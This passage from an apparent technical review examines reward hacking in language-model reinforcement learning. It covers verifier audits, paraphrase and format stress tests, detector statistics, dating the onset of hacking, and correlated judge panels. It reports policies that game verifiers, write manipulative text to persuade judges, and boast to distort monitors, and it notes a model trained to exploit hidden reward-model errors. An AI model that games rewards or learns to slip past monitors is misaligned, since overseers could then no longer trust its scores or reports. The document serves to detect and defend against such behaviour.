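The outcome-only verifier failed differently, by giving nearly every explanation full marks. The policy is given the decision, so its explanations almost always state it correctly. On 137 of the 150 steps, all eight explanations in a group received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them.

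Selection error separates the harmful verifiers from the harmless ones well here. The coarse, outdated and language-model verifiers all had selection errors below 0.1, and policies trained against them ended near the range of the two exact runs. An outdated verifier can still work when its scores are far too low, because GRPO-style training compares answers within a group, so how the answers rank matters more than how high the scores are.

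The signed gap is less informative about damage than Arunkumar and colleagues suggest. They estimate that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, but only after multiplying that error by the share of steps on which the policy actually updated. Before this adjustment, the sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise verifier have nearly the same selection error, and they did nearly the same damage. The sign matters more for whether the developer notices the damage. The noisy verifier's score ended well below the exact score, so a developer would have thought the run was going badly, while the sufficiency verifier's score looked excellent.

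The audit values in the table come from a second audit, which the researchers carried out after the first set of runs. They had done an earlier audit before training, on a fixed set of access rules, and it gave a selection error of 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.504 for outcome-only. The replication was therefore the real test of whether the audit values in the table could predict results.

### The size of the damage did not replicate

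Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code in a second software framework and, after recording their predictions, repeated the experiment under eight further configurations. Training against the sufficiency verifier again ended with a lower exact score than training against the exact verifier in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policies trained against the sufficiency verifier always cited more features than the exact-reward controls, and the verifier always overestimated their scores, by 0.14 to 0.24.

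The damage was much smaller in the new runs, however, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For the first new configuration, the formula fitted to the original runs predicted damage of 0.311, but the researchers measured 0.084. They tested several possible explanations, including the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision of the model and the amount of training, but none accounted for the difference.

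More fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did raise the damage in a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. This suggests that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit the verifier, although more fine-tuning of the Qwen model had no such effect. Developers can therefore use an audit like this one to help choose between verifiers and anticipate what a hack will look like, but not to predict how much quality a particular run will lose.

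The audit also depends on researchers choosing the right test explanations, and a policy may write something they did not think of. The alternative is to audit the verifier on the policy's own outputs. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) did this for programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, that check a policy's proposed mathematical counterexamples. An author with graduate-level training independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs, of which the programs had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The author traced no error to a faulty program and found no evidence of hacking, although a sample of this size can miss rare exploits. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training.

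### Using the second extractor in both directions

Arunkumar and colleagues used two extractors, the phrase-matching program and a language model (Claude Haiku), and swapped their roles between experiments.

In the first arrangement, the reward used the language model's extraction and the check used the phrase-matching program's. Both used the same scoring formula, so any gap could only come from differences in extraction. The policy ended with an exact score of 0.865, almost the same as the 0.871 average of the two runs with the exact reward. This is a good result for the language model, though it comes from a single run.

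The run also shows that an initial gap between the reward and the exact score can be misleading. Before training, the reward based on the language model's extraction averaged 0.884, compared with an exact score of 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. But on the audit's test explanations, the same extractor gave scores slightly below the exact ones, so the sign of the gap depended on which texts were measured. The low selection error predicted the run's outcome better than the initial gap did.

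In the second arrangement, the phrase-matching program supplied the training signal and the language model extracted the features for the final test. The researchers tested the policies on five sets of real access rules that none of them had trained on, with 16 requests per set.

| Model | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| Fine-tuned, before reinforcement learning | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.746 |
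| Exact reward, two runs | 0.754, 0.750 | 0.829, 0.804 | 0.740, 0.745 |
| Sufficiency reward (hacked) | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 |

The hacked policy had the highest $F_1$ of any model, although it still cited nearly everything. The language model probably read the policy's explanations correctly. The problem was the $F_1$ formula, which favors citing irrelevant features when there are few features in total. Suppose a set of rules has three features and two of them matter. An explanation that cites all three has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.80. One that cites only one relevant feature has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an $F_1$ of 0.67. Two of the five sets of real rules had just three features, so citing irrelevant ones lowered the score only slightly on those sets.

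A developer who looked only at $F_1$ would have picked the hacked policy. Its advantage came entirely from recall, with precision about the same as before reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to report the parts of a score as well as the total. A new extractor can't reveal a fault in the formula, just as a new judge can't reveal a fault in a rubric it shares with the training judge.

The paper describes this as damage that carried over to real rules, which is a little strong. The padding habit clearly carried over, since the difference in recall from the untrained model is very unlikely to be chance. But the differences in precision are small compared with their uncertainty, and the ranges for $F_1$ all overlap. The test also cannot show whether the policies trained on the exact reward had partly learned to satisfy the phrase-matching program, because the researchers changed the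 extractor and the access rules at the same time. Running the language-model extractor on the original 96 requests would separate the effects of these two changes.

### Changing the answer's wording

A developer can also keep the verifier the same and reword the answer without changing its reasoning. If the policy earned its score through good reasoning, the score should change little.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied this test to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small Qwen policy on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, using only the Skywork process reward model for reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

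They then took solutions to AIME problems from a different year and had a language model rephrase them. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246, and the trained policy's averaged 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's average was 0.472. The share of the gain that vanished is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% of the gain was also undeserved, since the policy's accuracy on its training problems had barely changed. Rephrasing removes only the part of an exploit that depends on exact wording. An elaborate but wrong argument is still elaborate after rephrasing, so the 43% is best read as a minimum for how much of the gain was undeserved.

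Earlier tests on ordinary solutions had not revealed this sensitivity, since rephrasing lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Tests with deliberately designed attacks were also unreliable. The researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. These strings raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but a second reward model, from Qwen, resisted them completely. However, when the researchers trained a policy against the Qwen model, the policy's reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped solving problems and only stated that it would solve them step by step. The Qwen model checks for mistakes, and this statement contains none. Rephrasing would probably not have exposed the hack, because the statement would be just as empty in other words.

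Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose a more general test. It changes an answer's format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and measures the average fall in its score, $\Delta_{\text{format}}$. It then keeps the format and changes the content, which gives $\Delta_{\text{content}}$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the test statistic is

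$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

A high $G$ means the score depends mostly on format. In one of the paper's examples, the score of a clear and concise summary fell by 0.08 when its format changed and by 0.15 when its content changed, so $G$ is 0.35, below the threshold of 0.6. The score of a repetitive summary full of bullet points and headers fell by 0.31 when its format changed and rose by 0.12 when its content changed. Its $G$ is 1.6, which is a clear warning but lies outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1.

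The Evaluator Stress Test's best-known results, a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, come from 2,156 episodes of classic reinforcement learning, such as Atari games and simulated robots. There, the test slightly changes features such as the simulation's physics, because a reward that depends on a bug tends to disappear when the physics changes. On 1,200 language-model outputs labelled by people, precision was 74.2% and recall 78.6%. About 17% of those outputs were hacks, so the test did much better than chance.

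The format and content changes contributed only part of this performance. The full system also tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores and whether the model's reasoning is valid. Removing the stress test lowered the system's $F_1$ on language-model outputs from 0.734 to 0.694, so a developer without human scores to compare against can expect weaker results.

The two rewording methods also use paraphrasing to test different things. Tiwari and colleagues treat it as a change of style, so a fall in the score after paraphrasing is evidence of exploitation. Akter and colleagues count it among their content changes, so the same fall would lower $G$ and make the answer look more legitimate. A policy that exploits particular phrases, as the one trained against Skywork did, could therefore pass the stress test. The test's precision also fell to 65.9% on outputs designed to evade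 it.

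## Deciding whether a gap between two scores is hacking

Two measurements of the same policy almost never agree exactly, whether the second comes from another judge, hidden tests or a different extractor, so a gap alone is weak evidence of hacking. To decide whether the policy is hacking, a developer has to check that the gap is growing by more than chance, and then look for a shortcut in the outputs that explains the growth.

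### Constant and changing biases

If the training judge always scores answers 10 points above their true quality and the held-out judge always scores them 20 points below, the gap is 30 points at every checkpoint, however good or bad the answers are. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only changes in the gap, not its size. Constant errors like these can't make the held-out score fall while the training score rises. In their medical run, the two scores moved in opposite directions after about step 240, so at least one judge's errors must have changed.

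A widening gap between two scores is weaker evidence of hacking than scores that move in opposite directions, because real biases are seldom constant. If a held-out judge wrongly rejects a fixed share of good answers, the gap widens as the policy improves, even though both scores rise. An extractor that misreads a fixed share of right answers has the same effect. If each judge's average score depends only on true quality and increases with it, the two scores cannot move in opposite directions.

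The argument fails if the held-out judge's errors depend on how the policy writes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, training might make answers better and longer, while the held-out judge penalizes length even when the extra material is useful. Its score may then fall while the training judge's score correctly rises, which is the same pattern that hacking would produce.

*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes a similar case in a coding experiment by Aether Research. One policy began to state, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect. The stronger held-out monitors then gave its honest programs higher suspicion scores, probably because these came with the same claims as its hacks. A developer who tracked only average suspicion would have overestimated the amount of hacking.

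A judge's bias can also hide a divergence. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy with a bonus for self-praise, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while a policy trained without the bonus reached 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors habits the policy had learned. A medical policy trained with the same bonus did lose points on Arena-Hard, so the effect depends on the task.

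### Evidence from the outputs

Looking at which criteria the held-out judge rejects can help distinguish a loss of quality from the judge's dislike of the policy's style. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the held-out judge passed 59.5% of the criteria that asked for examples at step 600, but only 41.9% of those that asked for comparisons. Dropping half the criteria at each training step raised the pass rate by 4 points for examples and 14 points for comparisons. This fits a policy that had stopped doing the harder analytical work. A judge that only disliked the formatting would more likely have marked down both kinds of criteria by similar amounts.

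Loss of diversity is another sign of hacking. Yang and colleagues measured entropy, which is low when the policy is nearly certain of each next token. Entropy averaged 0.295 with ordinary training and 0.347 with dropout over steps 300 to 600 of the science runs. The policy with ordinary training also gave mostly templated answers late in training. Low entropy alone is weak evidence, because a policy also becomes more certain when it has learned the right answers.

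People should also read samples, preferably without knowing which checkpoint each one comes from. In Wang and colleagues' study, five authors labelled the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers from before, around and after the onset of hacking. They couldn't see the training step or the reward. All five agreed on 85 answers, and on 34 of the other 35 their labels differed by only one level. The agreement is strong, but the labellers knew which shortcut to look for. In an ordinary run, the developer has to find the shortcut first, and comparing high-reward answers from early and late checkpoints is a good way to start.

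A real shortfall in quality can still be an honest failure. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In three scripted episodes, the visible score is 1.0 although the agent handled only three of six orders correctly:

- in the first, it makes honest mistakes on the other three
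- in the second, it marks the other three complete without doing them
- in the third, it removes the other three from the list

Kezendirane separates these cases by undoing any manipulation in the final state and recomputing the visible score. Clearing the unsupported completion marks lowers the score to 0.5, as does restoring the removed orders. The honest episode has nothing to undo, so its score stays at 1.0. A developer can check the hard-coded calendar program the same way, by deleting the stored answers and rerunning the visible tests. The method is precise but works only after someone has identified the suspected shortcut.

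### How many prompts a comparison needs

The gap can also grow by chance, because each score is an average over a limited number of prompts. The most efficient test uses the same prompts at both checkpoints. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the held-out score from the training judge's score at each checkpoint, and then subtracts the earlier gap from the later one. Let $\sigma_D$ be the standard deviation of these differences across prompts and $\delta$ the average growth that the developer wants to detect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of prompts required for paired comparisons of this kind:

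$$N = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of reporting a change when there is none, and $1-\beta$ is the power, or the probability of detecting a real change of size $\delta$. The $z$ values come from the standard normal distribution, and are 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points and the developer wants to detect a growth of 5 points,

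$$N = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 25}{5}\right)^2 = 14^2 = 196$$

Detecting half the growth takes four times as many prompts, or about 785. With the same spread, 1,000 prompts are enough to detect growth of about 2.2 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing, which means comparing models on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another, so much of the variation cancels. The same should hold for two checkpoints of one policy. If the gap has a standard deviation of 25 points at each checkpoint and a correlation of 0.5 between them, a paired test needs 196 prompts, while a test with new prompts at the second checkpoint needs 392 at each. Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard.

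The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Miller found that the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark was three times as large after accounting for groups of questions about the same passage. A check with prompts that overlap this much would need about nine times as many prompts as the formula gives.

Testing at every checkpoint also raises the risk of a false alarm. A run of 600 steps with a check every 20 steps has 30 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% significance would be 79%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 30, which raises the required number of prompts from 196 to about 400.

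### Detectors that score each output

Some detectors give each output a suspicion score. Their quality depends on how far apart the scores of hacks and non-hacks are. With $\mu$ for the mean score of each group and $\sigma$ for the typical standard deviation within a group (the root mean square of the two), the separation is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{non-hack}}}{\sigma}$$

A related measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hack. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the difference between two such scores has mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

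$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the Aether run with the boasting policy, one of the stronger monitors fell from a $d'$ of 3.75 to 1.25. The first corresponds to an AUROC of 0.996 and the second to about 0.81.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.81 can still miss most hacks. If the scores of hacks and honest outputs have the same spread, this AUROC corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.25. When the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of honest outputs trigger an alarm, the detector catches only 35% of hacks, compared with 98% at a $d'$ of 3.75.

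Good separation doesn't guarantee that an old threshold still works. If $d'$ stays at 3.75 but training lowers every output's score by 3 standard deviations, the AUROC is unchanged, but the old threshold catches only 19% of hacks. The Aether post suggests setting new thresholds after training, which requires some recent outputs that the developer knows are hacks or honest.

A detector that gives high scores to every output on hard problems will have a good AUROC if most hacks occur on those problems, even if it can't recognise a hack. *hacktrace* (2026) avoids this by computing AUROC separately for each programming problem that has both hacks and non-hacks (239 of its 315 test problems), then averaging the results.

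### False alarms when hacks are rare

When hacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on recorded attempts by AI agents at computer-terminal tasks. It has an AUROC of 0.947 and catches 83% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. About a third of the attempts in their data were hacks. The table shows what the same rates would mean for 10,000 outputs if hacks were rarer.

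| Share of outputs that are hacks | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2,739 | 335 | 89% |
| 10% | 830 | 450 | 65% |
| 1% | 83 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |

The last two rows are often the realistic ones at the start of a training run. In one of Kezendirane's studies, an agent submitted 288 episodes and attempted a known exploit in only four. An 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged 77 of the 275 honest episodes, so nearly all of its alarms were false.

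The share of outputs that the detector flags is more useful than any single alarm. At Belenky and colleagues' detection and false-alarm rates, that share rises from 5.8% to 12.8% as hacks go from 1% to 10% of outputs, a difference that is easy to see in a few thousand outputs. But this works only if those rates stay the same as the policy changes. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning from the detector's input, it caught only 8.5% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate. A policy that wrote out less of its reasoning could therefore appear to be hacking less.

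Language-model monitors can also describe an action without flagging it as a hack. In Kezendirane's task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 9 of 14 attempts at known exploits and only one of 35 honest failures. It then judged 25 episodes in which the agent raised its percentage by adding orders to its list and completing them, an exploit that Gemini's instructions did not name. Gemini flagged none of these, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra work. The 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that had not happened. A developer should therefore check the record of the run before accepting an alarm or its explanation.

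### Finding when hacking began

Wang and colleagues built the CHERRL environment to test whether a detector can find the step at which hacking starts. They plant known biases in the judge, as in the self-praise runs, so they can compare the training reward with the score without the bonus. They date the onset to the first step at which the average gap between these scores and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, both smoothed, each pass a threshold. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 combinations of thresholds, with the one for the shortcut share ranging from 15% to 30%. They use the most common result as the reference onset and the earliest and latest results as a range.

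Their detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model that can read samples, search for patterns and run Python. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards at each step, but not to the planted bias or the score without the bonus. It typically compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at several checkpoints, and then narrows down the point in training where the shortcut starts to spread.

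The researchers compared RHDA with a fixed monitor that used the same underlying model but had no tools. The monitor read three samples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

| Task and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
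| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Medical, friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

RHDA's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where the shortcut spread gradually. Its estimate for that run is still within the range. The fixed monitor missed three of the six runs, and a version that could also see the training reward missed the same three. A friendly closing sentence looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in most answers. General-purpose coding agents, which could also compare checkpoints, detected hacking in all six runs, but their errors were larger, totaling 198 to 420 steps.

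RHDA did well, but all six runs contained hacking, so the test can't show how often RHDA would flag a run without it. RHDA also used about 1.7 million tokens per run, compared with 0.1 million for the fixed monitor, so part of its advantage may come from reading more. The planted shortcuts leave visible traces in the text, and a subtler one, such as a plausible but wrong medical claim, would probably be harder to find. RHDA also sometimes misidentified the shortcut. In the medical run where the shortcut was using certain words, it named growing length instead, although its evidence included the planted "feel free" closing.

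Papers define the onset of hacking differently, so their onset steps are not directly comparable. *SimHack* uses the first step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a policy as hacking once exploiting outputs outnumber correct ones, or once its share of correct outputs falls below half of the base model's. These rules are useful for comparing experiments, but a developer should act before either threshold is reached.

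### After an alarm

The first step is to pause the run, keep its checkpoints and read high-reward samples from before and after the suspected onset. Wang and colleagues consider a case convincing if the shortcut is rare at first, then spreads quickly, and continues to earn reward afterwards. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is not enough to date the onset. In one development run, an agent that did this placed the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

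If the samples confirm hacking, the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint should predate the earliest plausible onset of hacking, because up to 30% of top-scoring answers may already contain the shortcut by the time the signals pass their thresholds. Repeatedly rolling back based on the same check makes that check less independent.

The developer should then repair the verifier before resuming, because the same reward will otherwise favour the same shortcut. Regrading saved outputs is a quick way to test the repair: known hacks should lose their reward, and legitimate answers should keep theirs. Restarting with a different random seed does not repair the verifier, and any extra delay before hacking returns may be chance. *SimHack* found that the onset of hacking varies so much between runs of one recipe that the median of five runs differed from the median of five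 others by 24% on average.

*SimHack* cites reports of loopholes appearing faster than developers could fix or filter them. Instead of repairing loopholes, it used simulations to choose the order of training prompts, which roughly doubled the number of steps before hacking became dominant. This gives the policy more time to learn the real task, but the loophole remains, so the developer has to keep checking.

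## When the held-out judge makes the same mistakes

If an output misleads both the training judge and the held-out judge, both scores rise and the run looks successful. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced this result in a controlled experiment and varied the training judge to find out when it happens.

### A policy that its held-out judge rated highly

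The held-out judge was gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model that served as the strong training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. It also scored about 164,000 other answers, which the researchers used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. These judges then supplied the reward for three policies, one Llama and two Qwen.

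Some of the training judges gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. Most reasoning judges learned to do this by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, a method called distillation. They then went through a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching gpt-oss-120b's scores.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the maximum training reward of 9, while the score from the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but the fall happened at every size. Adding a KL penalty didn't help, and neither did giving the training judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b. The held-out judge's scores therefore revealed the hacking, even though the training judges had been trained on its labels.

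With distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. The held-out score climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it consistently avoided the task and instead wrote text that persuaded the judge to give a high score. The held-out judge's instructions already said to treat manipulative outputs as very poor, and several revisions aimed at this strategy did not help.

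The table compares the training judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, multiplied by 100. The researchers measured it on ordinary answers before training any policy.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Held-out score exposed the hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Yes |
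| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | No |

Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't predict whether the held-out judge will detect hacking. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, more closely than the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge did, yet only training against the distilled judge produced hacks that gpt-oss-120b missed. Distillation seems to have passed on gpt-oss-120b's errors on unusual outputs, while training a judge on labels alone did not. The held-out score never entered the reward, but the policy was training against a partial copy of the held-out judge.

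Another possible explanation is that reasoning judges block the easy hacks and leave only those that also work on stronger judges. This is probably not the full explanation, because the judges without distillation also reasoned, and the 4-billion-parameter one agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as its distilled version did. The amount of reasoning copied also matters. When the researchers distilled an 8-billion-parameter judge from shorter reasoning (about 43 tokens per verdict instead of 982), the held-out score exposed hacking again.

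The same Llama policy also did well with a judge that played no part in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6% after an adjustment for style, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The benchmark's prompts and judging instructions also differ from those used in training.

Copied reasoning cannot explain this second result, since none of the training judges learned from GPT-4.1. The most likely explanation is a weakness common to many judges, but the evidence is limited because OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and the weakness could be specific to its models. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over the benchmark's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce.

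The strategy also worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and maths problems. The policy scored 39.1% there, still slightly higher than the much larger Qwen3-32B. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts and 90.8% on creative writing, again by producing manipulative outputs.

### How many independent votes a panel has

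An obvious response is to use several held-out judges. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If $n$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $r$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,r\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

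The effective number of judges, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of judges with uncorrelated errors whose average would be as accurate as the average of the panel's $n$ judges. It equals $n$ when $r$ is 0 and falls to 1 when $r$ is 1. As the panel grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$, so if $r$ is 0.44, even a very large panel has an $n_{\text{eff}}$ below 2.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite, reports that nine frontier judges from seven model families carry about two effective votes because their errors are correlated. On 1,000 pairs of answers where the better one was known, the average error correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 effective votes. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.39, which gives 2.18. Five of the nine judges would have provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four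 added very little.

The judges were also often wrong when they all agreed. On sentence questions where all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Across all the sentence questions, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the pairs of answers, the best judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%, but a developer needs questions with known answers to find out which judge is best.

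Changing the prompt's wording or the sampling temperature hardly affected the correlation between the judges' errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't remove the need for judges whose errors are independent, though this result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse in general.

Some of the measured correlation may come from the reference answers. For the sentence questions, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, and some questions are ambiguous. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that noise in a reference looks exactly like an error shared by every judge. Suppose the judges' errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2, so nine judges have 3.5 effective votes. If the reference has independent noise with variance 0.5, the measured correlation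 is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.47$$

and the panel appears to have only 1.9 votes. A second reference with independent errors can remove this distortion, because its noise does not correlate with the first one's.

However, ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of Kohli's result. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The pairs of answers also had definite correct choices. Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence questions, but that comparison favours people because Kohli samples their labels independently and uses the same annotators to define the right answer.

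The larger uncertainty is whether these figures apply to hacked outputs. Kohli measured errors on fixed classification and preference tasks, and the correlation could be quite different on open-ended answers from a policy trained against a judge. To use $n_{\text{eff}}$ for a training run, a developer should estimate it from expert-graded outputs at late checkpoints.

### Shared errors survive averaging

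Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ specific to judge $j$. If these parts are independent, the average error of $n$ judges has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{n}$$

With an error variance of 1 for each judge and a correlation of 0.44 between judges' errors, the shared part of the variance is 0.44 and the part specific to each judge is 0.56. Averaging nine judges reduces the specific part to 0.06 but leaves the shared part at 0.44, so about 88% of the remaining error variance is shared.

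Disagreement between the judges depends only on the part of each judge's error that the others don't share, so close agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can never settle whether they are. For example, suppose every judge gives longer answers higher scores. Longer answers may really be better, or all the judges may overrate length, and the scores would be exactly the same either way.

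The errors that judges share matter most when a policy searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab bound how much a panel's average score overstates the quality of the highest-scoring of $K$ answers. Leaving out any bias that applies equally to every answer to a prompt, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error if errors are normally distributed. For 1,000 answers and the numbers above, the bound is 3.7 for one judge. Nine correlated judges lower it to 2.6, while nine independent ones would lower it to 1.2.

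*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models with independent errors brings the policy closer to the intended one, but if the models share a bias, training produces a policy suited to that bias. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) fits this prediction. The reward was an average over four models from different families, including the policy's own base model. Accuracy on school maths problems improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising.

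In earlier work, Coste and colleagues combined five reward models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest of the five scores removed the late decline in quality, but only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Even small differences between judges can therefore help when many of their errors are specific to one judge.

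Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors that ensembles of reward models miss. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models in each set had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored its pick much lower than models from the same pretraining run did. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs also worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning.

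These differences did not eliminate hacking, because all the reward models still shared some preferences. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and policies trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. Eisenstein and colleagues also point to earlier work in which Bai and colleagues trained one reward model to supply the reward and another, on separate preference data, to measure the result. Both models had the same pretraining data, so the second may have underestimated the hacking.

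### Learning to please graders in general

A policy may also exploit an error that training never rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do this. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on artificial documents that described all 52 as real.

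They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the errors. They removed example answers in which any of the other five could have applied, and the simulated reward ignored those five. After training on the documents alone, the model exploited the errors about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. After this second stage of training, it exploited the 47 errors and the five held-out ones substantially more often.

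The model also exploited errors that it learned about only from the prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles and a question about one of them. A different article said that reward models favour code blocks, and the model put an unnecessary code block in its answer. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general tendency to do what it believed graders reward.

Keeping a held-out judge's scores out of training may therefore not be enough. A policy that has learned to please graders could exploit the judge's weaknesses if the policy's training data describe them, even if it never receives a reward from that judge. This is a realistic concern because researchers have published a lot about the biases of language-model judges.

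But the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. Marks and colleagues set out to create a model with this objective, and the documents they gave it described all five held-out errors. It is unclear whether Liu and colleagues' Llama policy had learned something similar or its strategy happened to work on GPT-4.1 as well.

### Which differences between judges help

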